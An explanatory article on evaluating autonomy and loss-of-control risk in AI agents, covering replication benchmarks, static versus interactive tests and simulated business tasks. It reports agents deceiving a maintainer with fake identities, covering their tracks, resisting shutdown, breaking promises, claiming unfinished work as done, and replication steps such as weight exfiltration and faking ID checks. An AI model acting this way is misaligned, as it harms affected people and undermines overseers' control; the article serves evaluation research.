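# Evaluating autonomy-related AI risks with interactive tests

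## What autonomy-related risk is and which abilities it depends on

Autonomy-related AI risk is the possibility that an AI system, acting on its own over many steps, causes serious harm that no person asked for and that people then struggle to stop. The concern is about as old as computing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. For most of the time since, researchers had no systems on which to test it. Now developers routinely connect large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to software that lets the models run commands, browse the web and spend money. Evaluators can give such a system a task and see how far it gets.

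The most serious form of autonomy-related risk is called "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The risk also includes smaller harms, such as an agent that, to finish its task, breaks into a server it isn't authorized to access.

### How an agent works

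A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, see the results and continue over many steps. This software is the scaffold, which many engineers now call the "harness". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" and distinguishes it from the environment, which is the computers, files, services and people that the agent can act on.

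The basic cycle has changed little since 2023. In that year Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and tried them on a dozen tasks. (They worked at the Alignment Research Center, in the evaluations team that later became the independent organisation METR.) Their agents ran like this:

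1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a goal, for instance to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and a description of the kinds of action available.
2. The model writes some text, which may include reasoning about the plan, and names the action it wants to take next.
3. The scaffold picks the action out of that text and carries it out, by running a command or loading a web page.
4. The scaffold adds the action and its outcome to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

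Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model signals that the task is finished or gets stuck and can't recover. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model replies with either a tool request, which the scaffold carries out before querying the model again, or a message to the user, which ends the cycle. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

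The feedback in step 4 separates an agent from a script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and submits the claim, but the company's system flags the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap. A fixed script would fail at this point. The agent sees the rejection, works out that it doesn't know the cap, asks the user whether it may look up the expense policy, and tries again with what it has learned. Customers want this behaviour, but it also appears below in a more worrying setting.

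### Autonomy risk and misuse

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but nothing can recall an email that an agent has sent or restore a file it has deleted. This is true no matter who is behind the harm, so it doesn't by itself distinguish autonomy-related risk from other risks.

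Autonomy-related risk is the risk that a system takes a harmful course of action without anyone telling it to. In misuse, by contrast, a person wants the harm and uses the system to cause it, as when a fraudster has an agent write and send phishing emails. Li and colleagues separate "direct misuse" from "autonomy and control risks", which include agents that copy themselves, acquire resources beyond their task or resist being shut down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar line between misuse and misalignment (a system's aims or behaviour diverging from what people intend), largely because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would exploit them. That does little good if the harm originates with the model, so the developer then has to train the model better and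 also monitor and restrict it in case the training failed.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a routine test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 attempts took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI's explanation is that it kept looking for ways to solve the challenge.

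AISI cautions against reading too much into this case. It had switched on internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some attempts a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Still, the case shows that things can go wrong when an agent pursues an assigned task too persistently, even if it hasn't developed its own purpose, as people often assume it must.

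Autonomy-related risk overlaps with misuse when a person deliberately releases an agent and tells it to spread and survive. Someone might do this out of malice or, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, because they believe AI systems should be freer of human control. The person's act is misuse, but the result looks like an autonomy problem because the system then has to keep itself going without help. It needs the same abilities whether or not a person told it to do this, so an evaluator doesn't have to settle who would want an agent to sustain itself before testing whether it could.

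### The cluster of abilities

Which abilities are these? Kinniment and colleagues gave the answer that most later work builds on. They called the cluster autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, and counted a system as capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- earn money, by honest freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
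- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The first two items make up most of what evaluators call resource acquisition, which also covers obtaining accounts and access.

None of these abilities is alarming on its own. Freelancers earn money online, companies rent servers by the hour, and engineers routinely install language models on new machines. The expenses agent used the fourth ability on the hotel bill. Developers are working hard to improve most of these abilities because people will pay for them, so a warning triggered whenever a model acquired one would go off constantly.

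The concern comes from combining these abilities. An agent can use money to buy computing power, run copies of itself on it, and earn more money through those copies. Adaptation lets this cycle continue when a bank closes an account or a website changes its login page. The cycle fails if any of these abilities is missing. For example, an agent that earns well but can't install itself elsewhere remains a single process that the machine's owner can switch off. If an agent can copy itself but earns less than its servers cost, its operation will shrink.

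Kinniment and colleagues worried less about any particular crime than about how risk assessment changes when an agent can copy itself outside human control. An evaluator ordinarily measures what one agent can do in a limited time and estimates from that the harm it might cause. If the agent can multiply, its measured ability no longer limits that harm, and the evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years of running time. The copies might retrain themselves, write better scaffolds, or work specifically on getting better at something like weapons design. Even crude schemes such as blackmail or ransomware become serious at that scale.

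Evidence on the separate steps of replication has been uneven. Bengio and colleagues report AISI results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Both did well on tasks about obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other parts of replication. Passing cloud providers' identity checks was one difficulty. In a separate laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented to it as its own weights. This demonstrates the copying step, but not earning money, paying for computing power or staying in operation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the newer replication experiments as early evidence about component abilities, and judges that current systems cannot yet bring about a full loss of control.

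### Keeping going

Every part of the four-part definition requires working for a long time without help, though the definition doesn't list this ability separately. Finding work, doing it, collecting payment, renting a server and getting a large model to run on it could easily take hundreds of steps, and small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single uncorrected error ruins the project, its chance of success over 500 steps is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the chance rises to about 61%. These numbers are invented and real errors aren't independent, but they show why the ability to work for long stretches is hard to separate from the ability to recover from mistakes.

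Memory is a second obstacle. An agent relies mostly on its growing prompt, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. The simplest of the 2023 agents dropped its earliest actions from the prompt when it reached the limit. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version that preserves the gist. Li and colleagues warn that the shortened history may lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and that in real incidents agents have gone on to take destructive actions their users had explicitly ruled out. The risk therefore depends on an agent's ability to operate for a long time, but long operation can also make safeguards fail without anyone noticing.

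Evidence on this point goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, because they lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. They added that the length of task agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The July incident also shows some ability to adapt. AISI reports that when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Another agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. None of this is replication, but it looks a good deal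 like switching strategy after failure.

### Why escape is not on the list

The 2023 definition leaves out the ability most people think of first, which is breaking out of the developer's computers. Kinniment and colleagues omitted it because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the model's weights were leaked or stolen. In that case the system is already outside and doesn't need to escape. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and push its abilities towards their limit. A definition that required escape would class such a system as safe because it hadn't escaped on its own.

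The definition therefore assumes that a system has access to its own weights, and covers whether it could then support itself and spread. For open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, this assumption holds from the day of release. Because of this assumption, ARA doesn't cover whether a model could get out of a well-guarded laboratory, or hide what it was doing while still inside one, so evaluators who care about those abilities need other tests. Bengio and colleagues list ARA as one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, alongside deception, persuasion and the evasion of oversight.

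### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a system can do when it tries. Propensity is how likely it is to do something when it has the chance and nobody has told it to. Kinniment and colleagues encountered this difference when their models kept refusing parts of a phishing task. The human overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence saying that the model would make a plan and let it continue, which usually worked. What the agent did next was evidence of its capability, but not of what it would have done if left alone.

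A harmful outcome requires capability, propensity and opportunity. Bengio and colleagues break opportunity down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels and resources the agent can reach, and what its operators have authorised it to do. A customer-service chatbot with no access to a cloud account can't rent servers, whatever its model's capabilities and propensities. Regulation has begun to follow the same division. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, AI developers must always assess loss of control as one of four risks, separately from offensive hacking, and are expected to consider a model's propensities and access to the world as well as its capabilities.

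Experts who disagree about loss of control mostly disagree about these factors. Some think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Opportunity also depends partly on capability. Operators decide what access an agent starts with, but an agent that can open accounts, earn money and persuade people can widen that access for itself.

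## Why question-and-answer tests are not enough

The easiest way to find out whether a model has these abilities would be to write a few hundred questions about renting servers, moving money and installing software, and mark its answers. This would be a static test, because the questions are fixed and the model's answers don't affect what it sees later. In an interactive test, the agent's actions change the environment and so change what it faces next. For example, a file the agent deletes by mistake at step 3 is still missing at step 40.

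When Kinniment and colleagues built their agents in 2023, they complained that benchmarks mostly consisted of short, self-contained tasks such as multiple-choice tests, while risk depends on how systems behave in real environments. A good exam often predicts how someone will do at a job, so this complaint needs an argument. There are four reasons, not equally strong, to expect exams to predict agents' behaviour badly: errors compound over many steps, success depends on noticing and repairing failures, some obstacles appear only when the agent acts, and a model's description of what it would do can differ from what it does with tools.

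### Errors compound

Static tests don't measure how well an agent repairs its errors, though the earlier 500-step example showed how much repair helps when small error rates compound. In a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and repairs nothing has about a 36% chance of finishing. An agent that makes as many first-try errors but repairs half of them gets through each step 97.5% of the time and has about a 60% chance of finishing. A static test that poses the 20 steps as separate questions gives both agents the same score, 95%, because it scores only the first answer to each question.

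*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t, so the agent's success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Two agents with 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step would score less than one percentage point apart on a static test, but the first has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, while the second has the same chance of completing 693.

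Evaluators can't rely on static tests to measure p on single questions and then calculate the rest, because the formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't stay the same. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. This required no planning and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would produce that result only if accuracy per step were about 95.5% or lower, but the model's accuracy on the first step was nearly perfect.

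Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers edited a model's earlier answers to include more errors, its accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

Reasoning models have a related weakness, though. They can do worse on a step merely because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered that accuracy. The longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to cause most of the effect in one model and about half in the other. Testing a step in isolation will therefore overestimate how accurately the agent performs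 it within a longer task.

The philosopher Toby Ord used success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task. He proposed in 2025 that the risk stays constant, then concluded in 2026 that it declines. Zhao argues that success rates can't establish which is right, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 20%, the average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After 20 steps nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1.3%, although no task has become easier.

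Compounding is a good reason to use long tests but a weak reason to build an environment, because the dictionary task exposed the problem without any files, websites or people.

### Noticing and repairing failures

The gap between 36% and 60% in the example came entirely from repair, and repair is much harder to test with questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

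If a static test included this log with the question "What went wrong?", the model would learn from the question that something had gone wrong, which is what the agent had failed to notice.

Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failures. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. Claude annotated the runs, with no human reading each one alongside it.

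Some of these failures may not involve missing knowledge. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put agents in simple grid worlds described in text and estimated what information the models held about their situation. The models often held the relevant information more reliably than they used it in choosing moves. A quiz about the state of the grid would have missed these failures to use information the models already had.

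### Obstacles that appear only in action

An agent trying to earn money online runs into sign-up forms, broken software and missing permissions. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often couldn't create accounts with services such as email providers, so for most tasks the researchers gave them the login details. In one run, a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, blocked the agent's browsing session. A human overseer ended the session, and the agent tried other approaches without completing the task. These agents could often write a plausible plan for work they then failed to carry out.

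This evidence is limited and dated, since it comes from 48 runs with models from 2023. A stronger reason to test obstacles in action is that evaluators can only write questions about obstacles they already know of, and describing an obstacle does part of the agent's work for it.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) illustrates this with a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a few paragraphs saying that its weights will be retired tomorrow, that it has the access needed to copy itself, and that copying would let it avoid retirement. It is then asked whether it will copy itself. In the paper's mock-up of what an agent would receive, the news comes in one cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a file directory. Nothing mentions copying. The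 agent would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement, that it could do something about this, and how.

Telling an agent about a hazard can greatly change its behaviour. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using tasks where the hazard was visible only on the screen, and the agents caused the harm. When the researchers added one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for the general-purpose models. An evaluator who had only described the hazard in words and asked about it would have seen the more careful behaviour.

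### What a model says and what it does

The cleanest way to compare what a model says with what it does is to give it the same situation in several forms. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) does this with 94 conflicts in which the model must either do harm to keep its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. All the results come from one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

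| Form of the test | What the model had to do | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Read the scenario and pick one of two options | 37.5% |
| Free text | Read the same scenario and describe its next action | 47.8% |
| Single tool call | Read the same scenario and call one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, everything stated | Act over several turns, knowing that only the harmful action keeps the goal | 45.3% |
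| Mailbox, action unstated | Infer from open messages which action keeps the goal | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, facts hidden | Find the messages first, then infer the action | 2.8% |

With the scenario held fixed, replacing a written answer with a tool call raised the harmful rate by 26 percentage points. That supports the usual worry that models behave worse than their written answers suggest. But in the mailbox results, the most realistic version had by far the lowest rate, 2.8%. In 84% of those runs, the model never resolved the conflict either way, so an evaluator who saw only the 2.8% might wrongly conclude that it had refused. A more capable model might have read the right messages and reached a decision, but we can't tell from the 2.8% which decision it would have made.

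Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used more models and a simpler comparison. They wrote each harmful request in matched versions, one for an ordinary chat and others for a model with tools. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and one might involve changing a student's grade. Five open models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, the models made an unsafe tool call on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

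The comparison isn't perfect, because the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools, which encourages a model to use them. The lowest figure is also easy to misread, because it comes from a model that called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

A serious objection to all this is that models usually do what they say they will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decision an agent stated with the action it took next. When software guessed the decision from free text, the two seemed to differ in 22% to 26% of cases, but the software had been picking up options that the models mentioned but didn't choose. When two models had to label their decisions explicitly, the mismatch fell to 0.7% for one and 1.8% for the other. Jaipersaud and Creager found something similar in another experiment. After a harmful one-word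 choice, the model made the matching tool call about 98% of the time, and after a refusal it acted harmfully only about 3% of the time.

These results are consistent with each other if the value of a model's statement as a guide to its actions depends on when and where the model makes it. A decision stated immediately before an action is a good guide to that action, and a much better one than an answer to a hypothetical question in a separate conversation, because so much else differs between the conversation and the action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that, compared with a model answering questions, an agent receives longer and messier inputs, has more actions available, gets feedback from its environment, and works inside a scaffold that prompts it to plan and remember. They concede that their evidence is preliminary.

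Even within one run, agents don't always do what they say. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in all six models tested where the final reply refused a request although the model had already made a forbidden tool call to fulfil it. This happened 219 times even when the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Some of these cases may be late refusals, since the researchers scored the text only after the tool calls had finished, but a late refusal doesn't prevent harm caused by the call itself.

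Promises over several turns are even less reliable. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated person hand an agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to shut down or give up computing power. Agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 runs across 15 models. In those runs, what agents said matched what they did only 43% of the time, and in 35% the agent promised to take the required step and never took it. The last two percentages cover only runs where the agent resisted, so they don't measure how often agents break promises in general. Some agents may also have just ended the conversation too early.

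Asking models to describe their own habits works poorly too. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models how they behave on 23 points, such as when they ask the user questions, and compared the answers with observed runs. The answers matched on 50.9% of the points, against 33.3% for random guessing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour. The raters judged ordinary written answers, so part of the problem is that models describe themselves badly even without tools.

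### When a static test is enough

Static tests are cheap, safe and easy to repeat exactly. They can also put every model at the same decision point. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers wrote partial records of an agent at work, each stopping just before an unsafe action, and checked whether the model would take it. Different models can then face an identical choice, whereas in a live run one of them might never get that far. Their model, Beam, took the unsafe action in 0.0% of these tests and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 0.9%. In live runs with another model as an interactive auditor, the rates were 14.5% and 47.0%. The fixed records made the comparison fair, but they would have been a very bad estimate of behaviour in the live runs. (The auditor could adapt its approach, which may account for some of the difference.)

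Static questions are also useful for deciding what to test next. Jaipersaud and Creager found that few-line versions of the conflicts produced much the same ranking as the full written scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Evaluators could run hundreds of short versions and build environments only for the worrying ones.

A question-and-answer test can measure a harm directly when the answer itself is the harm, as with instructions for making a weapon. It can also show that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Failing a question can rule out an ability if the question tests a true prerequisite for it. For example, a model that can't make sense of an error message even when someone points to it is unlikely to install itself on an unfamiliar server.

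True prerequisites are rarer than they look, however, because an agent can look things up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a model with tools scored 27.3% on questions about dates, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. It would have been wrong to treat the lower score as a limit on what an agent could do. The evaluator also has to check that the model failed because it couldn't answer, not because it refused or misread the format. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since knowing how to rent a server is only one part of doing it.

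### What interaction costs

Interactive tests take more work and carry more risk than question-and-answer tests. A forced-choice question needs one word of output, while a single run in SurvAIval can last 20 turns. A second model plays the human and invents the result of every tool call, and a third judges the behaviour afterwards. Kinniment and colleagues also needed people to check actions with effects in the real world, and one of their phishing runs took more than a hundred actions. Evaluators have to repeat runs because results vary. An agent that can act can also do damage during a test, as in AISI's July incident.

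Interactive tests can also break in ways that are hard to spot. In one part of a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 runs had ended when a model provider's content filter cut off the agent in charge. The scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Most of these failures were labeled as the fault of a different agent. A researcher using those labels to study agents' mistakes would have included failures caused by a software fault.

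Interactive tests don't necessarily agree with one another either. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The score was 0.10, no better than chance. The benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. Still, a model's ranking on one of them is poor evidence that it is safe in general.

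A model can also seem well behaved because it is incompetent, as in the unresolved mailbox runs. To account for this, *SEAM* pairs each harmful task with a matching harmless one. The five proprietary models caused harm far less often than the others, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless tasks, so they avoided harm partly by not completing tasks. Only one of the five, GPT-6.1 Sol on a low-effort setting, combined a low harmful rate (3.6%) with a high completion rate on the harmless tasks (83.6%).

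## Breaking the risk down into tasks an agent can attempt

Evaluators divide a feared outcome, such as an agent spreading across the internet, into smaller tasks that they can set safely. Letting the agent attempt the whole thing would be the most direct test, but if it succeeded, it would cause the accident they want to prevent. A bad division can undermine the rest of the evaluation, because evaluators learn nothing about a stage that has no task.

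### Working backwards from the harm

Evaluators first write down a path that leads to the harm. They divide the path into stages, work out which abilities an agent would need at each stage, and build several tasks to test each one. One task per ability would be too few, because an agent might fail it for an incidental reason, such as an odd button on a sign-up page.

AISI designed *RepliBench*, a set of tests about replication, by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study how a plane or a reactor might fail. Engineers start with the accident, list what would have to happen for it to occur, and break down each item the same way until they reach events simple enough to examine. AISI started with an AI agent copying itself across the internet, identified four abilities this would require, and kept dividing them until it could test each part, which produced 20 groups of tasks.

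| Stage | What the agent has to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled system | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures such as encryption |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run copies | Open a cloud-computing account, or fool a simple identity check with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie |
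| Replicating | Install itself on new machines | Set up a working copy that can set up a further copy |
| Persistence | Keep access to those machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |

The 2023 definition of ARA assumed that a system already had its own weights. AISI didn't, so the first row covers part of what that definition left out.

An agent must complete some branches of a fault tree, while others are alternatives. It needs both its weights and a machine to run them on, so failing to get either would stop it, but it needs only one way to pay for the machine. In AISI's tests in early 2025, every model failed an identity check modeled on those used by banks, but models were good at cryptocurrency transactions. An agent could avoid the check by finding a server company that accepts cryptocurrency. To show that a stage would stop an agent,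 evaluators therefore have to show that the agent fails on every route through that stage.

Evaluators can only test the routes they have thought of. A sympathetic person might lend the agent a bank account and a server, which would let it skip the identity check, the stage that AISI's models had the most trouble faking their way through. AISI allows for this by describing the check as a barrier for agents without human helpers.

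### The 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues had used three rules to choose the twelve tasks for their 2023 pilot:

- Each task had to be easier than the real thing. The researchers were fairly confident that any agent capable of ARA in messy real-world conditions could solve most or all of the twelve, so widespread failure would be evidence that an agent wasn't capable of it.
- The tasks had to range in difficulty. The easiest was to search a file system for a password. A complete phishing attack was among the hardest, and the researchers considered it nearly as difficult as ARA itself.
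- The tasks had to contain varied obstacles. If all twelve had depended on opening an email account, every score would have jumped at once when a model learned to open one, and nobody would have had any earlier warning.

Because of the first rule, an agent could pass all twelve tasks and still be unable to replicate.

The agents came nowhere near that point. Four agents each attempted every task once, for a total of 48 runs, and completed only the easiest tasks. The phishing run went wrong almost immediately. A GPT-4 agent had to get the login details of a particular Harvard student, who had consented to the test. It delegated the online research to a second agent without mentioning Harvard, and the second agent researched someone else with the same name. The first agent then made a completely unconvincing fake login page from a written summary of the real one. It tried to sign up for web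 hosting with a made-up email address instead of the account the researchers had provided, and finally got stuck clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page.

 

In another run, a Claude agent had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed wrong about where the scaffold was, then tested its restart script by trying to shut the scaffold down. The researchers had put a stand-in on the machine; if it had been the real scaffold, the agent would have shut itself down.

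Neither failure involved a rare skill. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from capable of ARA, but they did not extend this conclusion to agents of the near future, since better scaffolds, more training or larger models could each change the result. For example, with the same scaffold, the public version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, even though the training between the two versions targeted helpfulness and harmlessness rather than anything resembling replication.

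### Replication scores since the pilot

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores over time for 11 of the 20 RepliBench groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at the early steps (getting money and computing power) and struggled with the later ones (installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them).

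The early-2025 tests give more detail than such averages. AISI tried seven models on all 20 groups. On 15 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When AISI used the hardest variants, that fell to nine groups. This standard is generous, since an agent that succeeds on 7% of its attempts would meet it. Whether it is reasonable depends on the task. An agent can fail to open a cloud account nine times without much consequence, but one failed attempt to steal model weights might set off an alarm.

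Models sometimes failed these tests for reasons other than a lack of ability. Some took no action but claimed to have finished, and some skipped steps that looked unethical. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

AISI thought in 2025 that models would probably fail to replicate themselves in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Its tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions. But the 60% figure is more than a year old, and current models would probably do better. AISI expected progress especially on the identity check, because image generators were improving quickly. Knowing which stages still stop the best models would be more useful than a new average.

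Pass rates also don't distinguish a trivial copy from a dangerous one. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) tries to fix this by grading replication and persistence separately, each from level 0 to 5. Replication runs from copying a file within one folder to managing copies across many systems. Persistence runs from none to surviving in a machine's hardware. Eight models together passed 26 of 40 attempts at the benchmark's five tasks. The tasks only go up to level 2 on each scale, so no model could have scored higher. The default limits of one gigabyte of disk space and about ten megabytes of network traffic are also too small for copying a large model's weights, so an agent passes by copying its program but not the underlying model.

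The levels are more useful than SOCK's overall score, which combines success with speed, stealth and resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first on that score with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last because it was slow and used too many resources. This ranking is a poor guide to risk because being slow and wasteful doesn't stop a model from copying itself.

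### Running a simulated business

Obtaining resources is the stage with the most developed tests, partly because companies would like agents that can run a business. Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending-machine business, to test whether agents could do a simple job for a long time without losing track of what they were doing. They noted that it also tests the ability to acquire capital, which many dangerous scenarios require.

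The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

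The best model in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person with no preparation reached $844 in five hours. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and couldn't stock the machine. It then declared the business a failure, announced its closure, treated the continuing $2 fee as unexplained, and tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

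Net worth overstated how well the agents did because it counted unsold stock at the wholesale price. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than the original $500 in cash. Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, also made *Vending-Bench 2*, which scores only the bank balance after one simulated year. The job is also harder in this version because suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

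In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428. The best models work steadily all year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. The *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the leading score.

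General ability doesn't guarantee a good result. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model suspected it was being tested, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger business, in which each agent ran 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Agents started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. The researchers estimated demand from a real vending company's sales records. For comparison, they also ran the business without AI, using a fixed set of ordinary stock-control rules, which reached about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000 yuan and beat the rules in all three of its runs. None of the other four models matched the rules in any of their twelve runs.

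All 15 runs made money, but the agents still made mundane mistakes. Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites at once and had all 49 requests rejected because it had checked the total stock in the warehouse but not the stock of each product. In another run, it ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and hadn't recorded a sale in weeks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous visit. GLM-5.3-Flash made an impossible request, corrected it, and made the same request again five days later. This last case is relevant to the fourth part of the ARA definition because the agent recovered from its mistake each time but didn't change the habit that caused it.

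### Running a real business

The profits disappear when the customers are real. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses at the end of November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments, and that no human could help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

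| Model | Sales from five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

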